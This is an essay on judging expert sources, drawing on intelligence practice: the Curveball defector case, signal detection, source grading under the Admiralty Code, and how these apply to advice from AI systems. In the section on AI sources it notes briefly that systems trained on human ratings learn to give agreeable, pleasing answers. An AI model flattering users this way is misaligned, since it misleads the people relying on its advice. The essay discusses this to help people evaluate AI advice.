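# What military intelligence teaches about judging advisers who know more than we do, including AI

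## The problem of judging a source who knows more than you

Military intelligence is the collection and assessment of information about foreign forces, weapons and intentions for the commanders and governments who must act on it. Some of this information comes from satellites and intercepted messages, but some of the most valuable comes from people who have seen or heard what outsiders cannot, such as a technician in a missile factory or an officer on a general staff. The analysts who read these people's reports usually cannot go and look for themselves. Intelligence services have therefore developed practices such as grading sources, recording their past reports, checking their backgrounds, and assigning teams to argue against the prevailing view.

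People who take advice from artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty. On a growing number of questions, an AI system does better than the people consulting it, and they must decide whether to believe an answer they could not have worked out themselves. The intelligence practices could help, but each works only under certain conditions, and conditions that hold for a spy may not hold for an AI system.

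### From source to decision-maker

Suppose a technician tells a foreign intelligence officer that his own country's new missile has failed three tests. The technician is the source, a term for any person, document, device or AI system that a claim comes from. The officer is the collector, who deals with the source and writes up the conversation. An analyst in the officer's capital, who has never met the technician, weighs the report against satellite images and older reports and draws a conclusion. The decision-maker, perhaps a defence minister, reads a paragraph stating that conclusion and decides whether to buy interceptors.

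The collector, the analyst and the minister each have different information about the technician. The collector can watch him talk and knows how much money he asked for, but may know little about missiles and may be working in a second language. The analyst understands missiles but often has neither the technician's name nor a transcript, because collectors protect their sources' identities. The minister may see only one sentence, qualified with "probably".

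Every link in the chain can lose or distort information, and the losses compound. *From Unreliable Sources*, a paper that applies probability theory to intelligence from human sources, treats reliability as the share of the original information that survives transmission. If the technician heard about the tests from a friend whose account has a reliability of 0.5, and passes it on with a reliability of 0.9, the collector receives a report with a reliability of 0.45. An analyst cannot improve on that figure without other evidence.

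US rules are meant to give readers some of what the collector knew about a source. Under *ICD 203*, the directive that sets standards for American intelligence analysis, analysts should describe whatever affects the quality of their sources. The directive's examples include access (the source's opportunity to know what it reports), motivation, possible bias, expertise, and validation, which means testing a source's identity, access, motives and freedom from hostile control. A person who asks an AI system a question and acts on the answer is collector, analyst and decision-maker at once, and has no colleague who knows the source better.

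### Could it know, did it understand, is it telling the truth?

An analyst judging a source asks whether the source had access to the information, understood it, and is reporting it honestly. A source can fail on any one of these. A cook at a missile base may honestly report that trucks arrived at night but have no idea what they carried. A fabricator, meaning a source found to have invented its reports, may never have been near the base. A double agent, who appears to serve one side while working for the other, may have excellent access and understand everything, but lie about it.

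An outsider can sometimes settle one of these questions without knowing whether the report is true. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He has learned nothing about the cars, but he no longer has that reason to believe the speaker.

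Of the three, only understanding is disputed. *From Unreliable Sources* offers a counterexample in which a mole inside an intelligence service sends an unwitting colleague to feed the enemy material that the colleague believes is disinformation but is actually true. The colleague delivers good intelligence despite misunderstanding it. This counterexample holds for couriers but not for advisers, whose value lies in understanding the matter.

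### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who judges reports can accept a false one or reject a true one. Britain made the second mistake during the Second World War, when its main rocket expert declared that an object on a German test stand could not possibly be a rocket. He knew solid-fuel rockets, and a solid-fuel rocket of that size was impracticable. But the Germans had built the V-2, which burned liquid fuel, and Britain had no expert on liquid-fuel engines. Anyone judging a better-informed adviser is in the same position as the rocket expert, because sound evidence may lie outside what they know.

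The two errors pull against each other. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, explains why with a framework that grew out of the military problem of spotting aircraft on radar. Evidence comes in degrees, but the analyst must in the end sound an alert or stay quiet, and so needs a threshold. A high threshold produces few false alarms and many misses; a low one does the reverse. Moving it changes the mix of errors without making the analyst any better at telling signal from noise. The measure of that ability is

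d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Take an analyst who accepts 84 of every 100 true reports and 16 of every 100 false ones, which gives a d′ of about 2. After an embarrassment she resolves to accept no more than 2 false reports in 100. If her ability stays the same, she will now accept only about 50 of the 100 true ones.

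McClelland suspects that intelligence services lurch in this way after public failures. The missed warning of the attacks of 11 September 2001 preceded the false alarm over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, which rested partly on an account of mobile laboratories invented by the defector codenamed Curveball. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark did not judge an Iraqi jet to be hostile, and the jet fired two missiles at the ship, killing 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Two pairs of disasters cannot establish a pattern, and McClelland presents the link as a plausible guess. Experiments provide firmer evidence that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of the two errors change.

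The only way to reduce both errors together is to get better at telling true claims from false ones, and the practices of intelligence services are worthwhile to the extent that they achieve this. Counting correct judgements is not enough to establish whether they do. If 98 of an AI system's 100 answers are true, a user who believes all of them is right 98% of the time but has no ability to spot the two false ones.

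### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Goldman asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other. His novice has no opinions on the subject, or none that he trusts enough to use, and will not become an expert before he has to choose. Goldman rejects the philosopher John Hardwig's claim that such reliance is necessarily blind. A novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have his own reasons to think the expert's are good. Goldman lists five places to look for such reasons, and each has a rough counterpart in intelligence work.

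One way for a novice to judge experts is by their arguments. Much of what experts say to each other is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot judge whether it is true, so he can seldom accept a conclusion on its merits. But he can watch how the dispute goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more, though recognising a real rebuttal may itself take expertise. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since coaching produces them too, and AI systems write smoothly whether they are right or wrong. Intelligence services stage such disputes with red cells, groups assigned to challenge the prevailing view or to think as an adversary would. They also use structured analytic techniques, which are written step-by-step procedures that open an analyst's reasoning to criticism.

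Agreement among experts corresponds to corroboration, which is support for a report from a second source that did not get its information from the first. Counting how many experts agree can mislead, since ten followers who believe whatever their guru believes add nothing to his word. Goldman makes the point with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert is four times as likely to assert a claim when it is true as when it is false. If a colleague merely copies her, the ratio for the pair is still four, but if an equally good colleague reached the same view independently, it is sixteen. For the colleague's agreement to count, he must be more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong. Intelligence officers call the copying case circular reporting, in which one original claim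 arrives by several routes and is mistaken for reports from several sources. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption.

A novice can also ask how other experts rate the expert, either directly or by looking at degrees and licences. Intelligence services do something similar when they grade reports, commonly using a letter for source reliability (how far the source can be trusted in general) and a number for information credibility (how likely this particular report is to be true, given what else is known). Such ratings require a competent rater, and if an AI system outperforms every human in a field, the only raters at its level are other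 AI systems.

A source's interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Checking who sponsored a paper serves the same purpose as vetting a spy's motives. A bias shared by a whole field is far harder for a novice to see, because there is no unbiased expert to compare the others with.

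Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's claim when it is made may be able to check it later. In 2000 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. A novice can see, without learning astronomy, that someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Intelligence services keep records of their sources' past reports for this reason. The method works only if the earlier claims can now be checked and resemble the new one. *From Unreliable Sources* warns that an adversary can exploit any difference between the old claims and the new one by supplying many true but unimportant reports before one large lie.

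### When the source is an AI

Superhuman AI advice is advice from an AI that is better at the question at hand than the people who must judge the advice, even if it does not surpass everyone at everything. Many ordinary consultations in late 2026 already qualify. People can sometimes still check such advice. If an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove, and writes the proof in a formal language, a program can check every step. But suppose a government asks whether a rival will back down if the navy sends ships into a disputed strait, and the system answers yes. Nobody can test that answer before the ships sail, and if they stay in port nobody will ever find out whether it was right. The answer is an uncheckable claim, meaning one that the evaluator cannot confirm or refute by independent means before having to act.

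Three former US national security officers, one of whom ran CIA operations for 25 years, think people should handle AI systems as case officers handle spies. In *A Spy's Guide to Running AI*, O'Neil, Lawler and Mears compare the systems with two sources from their own careers whose reporting checked out for months and then turned out to be wrong in key places. Both sources were well placed and neither was exactly lying, but they had learned what their handlers wanted to hear and filled the gaps in their knowledge with inference.

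Their remedy starts with choosing a system for its record on the specific task and asking what it does when it does not know the answer. Users should break a problem into separate questions, then ask what assumptions the answer depends on and what would change it. After each consultation, they should record the question, the exact prompt, the output, and which parts of it have support. They should also record what they believe independently of the AI, what they did, and whether the answer held up. If a system fails badly and nobody can explain why, they should trust it less. If the provider updates or retrains it, they should treat it as a new source and validate it again.

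This procedure is sensible and most of it takes little effort, and the written record would supply the scores that McClelland finds missing in intelligence work. However, O'Neil and colleagues argue from experience and report no trial showing that people judge AI answers better when they follow the procedure. They also assume that the human interprets better than the AI, which only collects and summarises. If the AI is the better interpreter, users can still find disagreements by comparing its answers with their own independent opinions, but they can no longer tell from this who is right.

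Others from the profession are warier. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer, expects AI to increase the value of human sources whom officers have tested over time, partly because it will make fabrication so easy. An agent could give a language model his colleagues' names, an organisation chart and his own past reports, and get plausible stories to sell. He also argues that an officer planning a route to detect surveillance should neither ignore AI tools nor trust them entirely, because the other side can run the same tools and predict the route. That objection holds even if the AI's advice is excellent. A more common complaint is that no amount of training data can settle intelligence questions, because they depend on the private intentions of a few leaders and on evidence that opponents have planted. This is true, but human analysts face the same difficulty.

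The comparison with a spy also breaks down in several places:

- An evaluator can put the same question to an AI thousands of times, in fresh sessions and different words. A spy who hears a question twice may guess that someone is testing him. Scattered answers are a warning, though identical ones prove little, since a system can make the same mistake every time.
- Developers can copy an AI. Evaluators can then run a copy through invented situations to which they already know the answer, without endangering an operation. Copying also spreads any flaw to everyone who uses the model, and a thousand copies in agreement amount to one source.
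- Researchers can inspect an AI in part, by examining the internal computations that produce an answer. They cannot yet read off a full account of why it gave that answer.
- A provider can replace an AI overnight with a new version under the same name, and the track record then belongs to a system that is no longer in use.
- An AI has no life outside the exchange. Investigators who vet a spy can look into his job, travel, debts and friends. With an AI they have to look at how its developers made it, and at what those developers stand to gain. O'Neil and colleagues point to one motive-like bias that comes from training: people tend to give higher ratings to agreeable answers, so systems trained on those ratings learn to please.

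## Curveball: how one unchecked source became a national judgment

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They were wrong. They had relied mainly on one defector, known as Curveball, whom no American had been able to question. The judgment appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out the agencies' joint view, and reached Congress days before the vote on authorising war.

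The fullest account of the episode is the *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed. The commissioners read internal messages and interviewed hundreds of officials, but they did not speak to Curveball or to the Germans who handled him. The Los Angeles Times filled part of this gap later that year with its investigation *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, for which it interviewed five German intelligence officials.

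### A story at third hand

Curveball was a chemical engineer in his late twenties who flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. He first said he had embezzled Iraqi government money and faced prison at home. At a refugee centre near Nuremberg, where many other Iraqis were waiting for visas, he changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to produce biological agents. The German foreign intelligence service, the BND, gave him two case officers and a team of scientists, and questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001.

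He described a programme of mobile factories, started in 1995 to evade United Nations inspectors, and said one unit had begun production as early as 1997. He also reported a 1998 accident that killed 12 workers and, according to the WMD Commission, claimed to have been there. The German officials told the Los Angeles Times that he had only heard rumours of an accident, and had never claimed to have made biological agents or seen anyone make them. These officials spoke anonymously after the story had collapsed, and had an interest in showing that the Americans had exaggerated it.

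The Americans were also unsure what Curveball had claimed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* (2004), the US officer responsible for his reports told a Senate committee that Curveball had never said the project produced biological agents. The officer's agency then issued a correction, and the officer explained that he had misread some of the reports.

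The route the information took made such confusion easy. Curveball spoke a mixture of Arabic and English, and later some German. The BND summarised his statements in German. Defense HUMINT, the branch of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency that collects reports from human sources, translated the summaries into English and sent them to the CIA and other agencies. The BND would not let Americans question him, saying that he disliked them and spoke no English. Defense HUMINT nevertheless distributed 95 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

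### From "could have" to "has"

American judgments about Iraq's biological weapons hardened in steps:

| Date | What the agencies told policymakers |
|---|---|
| May 1999 | Iraq is "probably continuing work" on biological agents |
| December 2000 | New information "suggests" large, concealed production, but the agencies "cannot confirm" that Iraq has produced agents |
| October 2001 | Iraq continues to produce at least three agents |
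| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production units (CIA director George Tenet, to senators) |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons, and its programme is larger than before the 1991 Gulf War |

Curveball supplied nothing new after September 2001, yet the agencies became more certain over the following year. Other evidence contributed, such as factories with both civilian and military uses and old stockpiles that Iraq had not accounted for. But the WMD Commission found that information about mobile units was instrumental in raising the assessment, and that almost all of it came from Curveball. The Los Angeles Times reports that analysts also extrapolated, calculating the most that seven mobile laboratories could produce running nonstop, although Curveball said he had seen one.

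The commissioners call this layering: analysts build one judgment on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. Layering also affected judgments about chemical weapons. Some specialists had been increasingly inclined to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then they read Curveball's reports and reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Curveball had claimed no inside knowledge of chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* (2005).

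### Why the analysts believed him

The analysts had good reason to suspect that Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme. In 1995 its government admitted that before the Gulf War it had produced about 30,000 litres of biological agents, far more than American intelligence had estimated. UN inspectors had already wondered whether Iraq was using mobile factories, and in 1994, acting on an Israeli tip, they stopped trucks in Baghdad and found ice cream inside. The WMD Commission faults the analysts for what they accepted as confirmation, not for their initial suspicion.

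They were first impressed by the detail. Curveball gave dimensions and temperature ranges, sketched the equipment and named more than a dozen colleagues. This was evidence that he understood process engineering and knew some of the people and places involved, but much weaker evidence that the trucks existed. CIA officials later concluded that he had combined facts, internet research and office gossip.

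Some of Curveball's claims held up when checked. He said that an agricultural project provided cover for the weapons programme, and the project existed. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the invasion, reported that the project had built ten legitimate but rather poor systems for treating seed (copy posted by Leading to War, 2004). Satellites also photographed buildings where he said the trucks were hidden, which confirmed only that he knew where some buildings were. A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that colleagues counted these pictures as corroboration although they showed no sign of the trucks, the Los Angeles Times reported.

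The gaps in his story also helped him. He could not say which microbes the trucks were meant to produce, or whether the system worked. A BND analyst told the Los Angeles Times that it would have been easier to assume he was lying if he had claimed expertise in biological weapons. This is reasonable for one witness, but if analysts count both detail and vagueness in a source's favour, it is hard to see what he could have said to lose their trust.

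A CIA memorandum of December 2002 also listed, among the reasons to believe Curveball, "confirmation/replication of the described design by U.S. contractors (it works)". Leitenberg (2006), in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, tried to find out what the contractors had done and concluded that they had apparently produced only drawings. Artists at Battelle, a research contractor, had illustrated the equipment that the CIA and Battelle thought such trucks would need. Apparently nobody built a mock-up or produced any biological agent, or even a harmless substitute.

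Leitenberg also thinks the artists did not work from Curveball's descriptions, but the Los Angeles Times reported that CIA artists worked from Curveball's sketches, so the origin of the drawings remains uncertain. Another contractor built a mobile germ factory, almost certainly to train American commandos who might have to capture one. According to OODA Loop's summary of press reports from 2003, all its parts were real but it was never "plugged in". Leitenberg could not rule out that the factory made some CIA officials more confident in the drawings.

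Even a working copy would have shown only that someone could brew biological agents on a truck, which few of the analysts doubted, and not that Iraq had done so. The WMD Commission found the same mistake in the nuclear part of the estimate. Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, but most agencies concluded that Iraq meant them for uranium centrifuges because they could be used that way.

Finally, the story fitted what the analysts expected. Curveball dated the mobile programme to 1995, about when inspectors were exposing Iraq's fixed biological weapons plant. A move to trucks would have been a logical response, but a liar could work that out too. A former US official who helped to question about 50 Iraqi émigrés in Germany told the Los Angeles Times that they "were adept at feeding us what we wanted to hear". If an informed liar is nearly as likely as a real witness to tell the expected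 story, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the fit is almost no evidence that the story is true. The analysts also risked counting their suspicion twice, first as a reason to believe Curveball and then as something he had confirmed.

### The wall and the fruitless searches

The one site Curveball said he had worked at was Djerf al-Naddaf, a group of warehouses near Baghdad. He helped the Germans build a scale model of it, which showed how trucks entered and left the main building. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noticed that satellite images showed a wall across the path the trucks were supposed to take.

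Images had shown a wall at the site since May 1997, but Curveball did not know about it. American analysts "set that information aside", one of them told the WMD Commission, because they could not reconcile it with the rest of his story, which seemed plausible. They speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites, with some support from 1998 information indicating that the Iraqis had broken and rebuilt part of it. They were wrong, as the wall was solid and six feet high. Curveball's ignorance of it suggests that he had not been at the site after the Iraqis built it.

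Analysts treated failed searches the same way. In September 2001 the CIA told the secretary of defense in a memorandum that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors "indicate they are well hidden". Another source reported that Iraqis were filling warheads at a mobile plant near Baghdad. When satellites could not find the plant, analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding it.

The failed search for the trucks was evidence against Curveball, because searches fail more often when there is nothing to find. The evidence was weak, since Iraq had deceived inspectors and trucks are easy to hide. But an analyst who reads the failure as a sign of good concealment is already assuming that the trucks exist. The WMD Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commissioners that only specific information from a well-placed, reliable human source could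 have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme, and they had no such source.

### The argument of December 2002

People who dealt with Curveball, or with those who did, had been uneasy for some time. In May 2000 the BND let one American, a Pentagon official on loan to the CIA, meet him to test whether he had been exposed to a biological agent in the accident. The test was inconclusive. The visitor, whom the Germans introduced as one of their own, noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. Early in 2001 the Germans reported that he was "out of control" and that they could not find him. In April 2002 another service, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as Britain's MI6, told the CIA it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

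On 19 December 2002 an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle what the agency thought of Curveball. The two main speakers knew different things about the case. One was the operations officer whose group dealt with the Germans. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) names her as Margaret Henoch. The other was an analyst from WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, who knew the reports better than anyone.

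Henoch argued that nobody had vetted Curveball and that the CIA should not rely on him. Curveball's memory had improved while he needed help with resettlement, and he had become less forthcoming once he had permission to stay in Germany. The Germans also had doubts about him. The analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. Henoch answered that this support showed only that Curveball had been to the place he described, and that he could have found some of his technical knowledge in public sources. One participant told the Los Angeles Times that when the analyst said she had confirmed many details on the internet, Henoch burst out that Curveball had got them there too. The analyst also doubted that Henoch knew the reports well enough to judge them.

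The analyst prevailed. McLaughlin's aide later told the WMD Commission that he regarded her as the "master" of the case and looked to her for answers. But she and Henoch were largely answering different questions. Her evidence concerned whether Curveball understood the technology, while Henoch's concerned whether he had had access to a weapons programme and was telling the truth about it. The analyst's thorough knowledge of the reports could not settle Henoch's questions, because all the reports came from Curveball.

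Henoch's case also had limits. Genuine defectors also drink, panic and bargain, and she had no proof that Curveball was lying. In an email before the meeting, she wrote that he had "some access to some of this information" and had possibly been "embellishing, a bit". Given what the CIA knew that week, the fair conclusion was that his claims were unverified.

The aide's memorandum on the meeting, dated 20 December, began with the reasons to believe Curveball, which it presented as the result of "an exhaustive review". Further down, it recorded that the Germans refused direct access to him and might be starting to think less of him themselves. Henoch says she also took her doubts to James Pavitt, head of the CIA's clandestine service, who told her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that analysts should. Pavitt did not recall the meeting but agreed that the decision belonged to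 the analysts.

### "Multiple sources" and "credible"

By the aide's own reckoning, if the CIA dropped Curveball, it had one other human source on mobile factories, "but not much more". Readers of the October estimate could not have guessed this. Its drafters attributed the judgment to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four. Curveball had provided about 100 reports and the others one each, and all three of the others failed:

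- A defector linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign service soon judged him a fabricator. Defense HUMINT issued a warning in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, and by July analysts were using it again. In the estimate they cited him by way of a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted an unnamed defector.
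- An asylum seeker reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities. In October 2003 he flatly contradicted this. Defense HUMINT never explained the reversal to the CIA, and never recalled or corrected the report.
- A third man reported fermentation equipment on trucks and railway cars. The CIA later discovered that the information attributed to him had not come directly from him.

Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, four former senior intelligence officers, reviewed the prewar work on Iraq for the CIA. Their 2005 paper, *Issues for the US Intelligence Community*, found that analysts also overcounted their sources because the clandestine service too often described the same source in different words. British analysts were more careful. In an assessment quoted in the UK Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, they attributed the claim about mobile facilities to "one source".

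The estimate also misled readers by describing Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence community deemed "credible." The word apparently meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but the WMD Commission notes that a lay reader would have taken it as a judgment of the man himself. Letter-and-number grades are meant to keep those two judgments separate. The description also omitted that the United States had never had direct access to him and that the Germans found him difficult to handle.

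The two governments also drew confidence from each other. German officials told the Los Angeles Times that their American colleagues kept assuring them there were three or four sources. McLaughlin took German permission to use the material publicly as a sign that the Germans trusted it. Joschka Fischer, then the German foreign minister, disputes that reading, writing in a memoir quoted by Common Dreams (2011) that Germany passed on the information with a warning that it was unverified and might be completely wrong.

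Tyler Drumheller, the head of the CIA's European division, also assumed there was other evidence. He told the WMD Commission that he first thought the German doubts were "no big deal" because he could not imagine that the whole case rested on Curveball.

### Who was supposed to vet him?

Defense HUMINT did not try to establish whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its officials told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit", and that if analysts found the information believable, that validated the source. The analysts could judge whether his reports were consistent and technically possible, but they could not tell from the reports whether he had held the job he claimed, what he wanted, or whether someone was controlling him. The collectors were responsible for finding that out. Each side treated the other's acceptance of Curveball as a reason for its own. When a CIA office wrote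 in February 2003 that nobody had vetted him, a division chief at Defense HUMINT told a subordinate that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable.

Defense HUMINT replied that it could not validate Curveball without meeting him. The excuse has some force, because intelligence services guard their sources. A former CIA officer admitted to the Los Angeles Times that the CIA would never have let the Germans meet one of its sources. The commissioners accept that Defense HUMINT could hardly have demanded access. But the CIA routinely assesses sources it cannot meet, and the commissioners think the agency's leaders should have pressed harder, even if that did some harm to relations with Germany. After Tenet intervened personally in November 2003, the head of the German service agreed to a meeting, although several of his senior officers threatened to resign over it.

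### Who was warned?

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons factories on wheels. He cited four sources. One, an eyewitness, was Curveball, and another was the man whom Defense HUMINT had declared a fabricator nine months earlier. Powell and his staff had spent days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful material from the speech. The WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone there told him of the doubts about Curveball.

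Drumheller says he tried to keep Curveball's claims out of the speech. He told the commissioners that in September or early October 2002 a German intelligence officer had warned him over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. He says that when he saw a draft of the speech, he crossed out the passages based on Curveball and went to McLaughlin, who answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also says he raised the problem with Tenet by phone the night before the speech. Tenet remembers a call about a phone number but no mention of Curveball.

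McLaughlin replied in a statement of 1 April 2005, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has posted. He said he had "absolutely no recall" of the conversation, that no such meeting appeared on his calendar, and that nobody had sent him that view in writing. He did remember being assured that Curveball had produced close to a hundred reports, that a laboratory had found the designs workable, that UN inspectors had found documents about mobile production, and that officials from four countries had judged the reporting credible at a conference in 2001.

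McLaughlin also asked why his officers, if they had known the source was unreliable, had passed up so many chances to say so. A German warning in the autumn of 2002 should have led at once to a formal notice and the withdrawal of some or all of the reports, but nobody wrote a notice. He said that nobody objected when the estimate appeared, or came to him or Tenet after the speech.

Drumheller's account has some support. Henoch remembered him describing the exchange with McLaughlin soon afterwards, and Pavitt remembered hearing about it from him. Another officer recalled that Drumheller had objected to using Curveball in the speech. On 3 February the division emailed McLaughlin's aide that the Germans "cannot vouch for the validity of the information" and feared that Curveball had not had direct access. McLaughlin remembered asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February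 and receiving strong assurances. But Prados notes that, by Tenet's account, the German officer later denied using the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify.

The WMD Commission concluded that the doubts reached McLaughlin in some form, but possibly without the details that made them serious. The criticism became milder as it rose through the CIA, and milder still when officers put it in writing. This explanation fits the documents better than either man's version alone. The commissioners quote no message to McLaughlin's office that calls Curveball a fabricator, but they quote several that would have given a careful reader reason to pause.

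The day before the speech, the American who had met Curveball emailed his concerns to the deputy head of the CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons. The deputy's reply, which the Los Angeles Times published, said that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said, and that "the powers that be" probably did not care whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. He added that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning", but nothing suggests that anyone gave one. The commissioners found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' assessments, but an officer who thinks the decision to go to war is already made has less reason to challenge a source.

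### The recall

UN inspectors reached Djerf al-Naddaf within days of the speech. They found a solid wall where Curveball had described doors, and their samples contained no trace of biological agents. The invasion went ahead in March. That spring, American and allied forces captured two trailers that looked like the mobile factories. Curveball looked at photographs and said he recognised some of the components. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

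The CIA's own investigators then went to Baghdad and vetted Curveball's account. They learned that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began. His supposed colleagues on the project did not know him. Travel records showed that he had been outside Iraq at the time of the accident he described. By the end of October 2003 the investigators believed his reporting was "all false", but CIA managers were slow to agree. One analyst who pressed the point was "read the riot act", in words quoted by the Los Angeles Times, and lost his place in the office.

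In March 2004 a CIA officer finally questioned Curveball and showed him the satellite images, but he could not explain the wall. In May the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all his reports. According to a declassified assessment in the National Archives, he "fabricated his claimed access" to a mobile weapons project. The CIA thinks he wanted asylum, and it found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed him.

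### Where a check was missing

The failures came at different points on the route from Curveball to Powell, and some would have been much easier to prevent than others:

1. Nobody confirmed that Curveball had held the job he described. His personnel file and former supervisors were in Baghdad, out of American reach before the war, so this check may have been impossible. The collectors could still have marked every report to show that his access was unconfirmed.
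2. No American analyst compared the translated summaries with the original interviews. The CIA asked for the German transcripts on 24 January 2003, three years after the first reports, and wanted them within three days. It did not get them in time.
3. Defense HUMINT had no procedure for attaching a fabrication warning to reports it had already sent out, so analysts had to remember which reports were bad. It has since introduced one. In 2005 the agencies still had no electronic means of tracing which finished papers relied on which source.
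4. The analysts did not decide in advance what evidence would count against Curveball. The wall could have served as a test. Once UN inspectors went to the site, they needed three and a half hours.
5. The drafters of the October estimate did not state how much depended on one man, although a single sentence would have been enough. They also dropped the warning from December 2000 that the agencies could not confirm production.
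6. No rule required the CIA to tell Powell that its own officers disagreed about his main source. Henoch and Drumheller had to rely on emails, meetings with aides and a late-night telephone call, and the people they say they warned remember almost none of it.

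## Grading sources and reports

During the Second World War, the Naval Intelligence Division of the British Admiralty devised the Admiralty Code, which has since given intelligence services a standard way to mark their doubts about a source. NATO and the US Army also use it. Each report carries a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information, so readers who will never meet the source can see both grades.

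### The two scales

*STANAG 2511*, a NATO standardisation agreement of 2003, defines six grades for sources:

| Letter | Source reliability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but open to some doubt in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally, and worth some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Used before, and unreliable more often than not |
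| E | Unreliable | Used before, and worth no confidence |
| F | Cannot be judged | Not used before |

It defines six more for the information:

| Number | Information credibility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly from a different source than the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | Perhaps not independent, but likely in view of earlier reports |
| 3 | Possibly true | Not well confirmed, but consistent with the target's known behaviour |
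| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
| 6 | Cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

The officer or unit that sends in a report normally grades it, and an analyst elsewhere has to interpret the grade. Suppose the missile technician who reports three failed tests has delivered five reports over the past three years, of which four proved right and one remains unresolved. That record makes him a B. His new report fits what analysts know of a slow and troubled programme, but nothing confirms it, so the collector grades it B3. If two engineers unconnected to him had also mentioned the failures in an intercepted call, the grade would be B1. If radar had tracked three successful flights on the same dates, it would be B5. If he instead reported that the factory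 had begun work on a device nobody had heard of, that report would be B6.

NATO's rules require graders to consider the letter and the number independently. Good sources are sometimes wrong and bad ones sometimes right, and separate grades let a reader see when a trusted source has sent something implausible. They also guard against double counting. If the collector gives the report a better number because he likes the technician, an analyst who sees a B beside that number will credit the technician twice.

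The code has no letter for a source whom collectors use often but never check. F is for a source whom nobody has used before. By that definition Curveball was no longer an F after dozens of reports, but nobody had confirmed his access, so nobody had grounds for giving him any other letter. The number has a different weakness. Grades 3 to 5 measure how well a report fits what analysts already believe, so a false report that meets their expectations gets a 3, while a true but surprising one gets a worse grade, a 4 or a 5.

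### How people use the grades

Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the code in a US Army field exercise in the 1960s, and Samet (1975) gives their results in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*. Fewer than half of the reports carried both grades. Among those that did, 87% had a letter and a number of the same rank (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), and B2 alone accounted for 74%. Some of this clustering may be accurate, since good sources tend to send true reports. But when three-quarters of reports have the same grade, it does little to help a reader choose between them. One explanation, quoted in *From Unreliable Sources*, is that B2 is the safest grade to give because it marks the information as worth having without making the grader look overconfident or uncritical.

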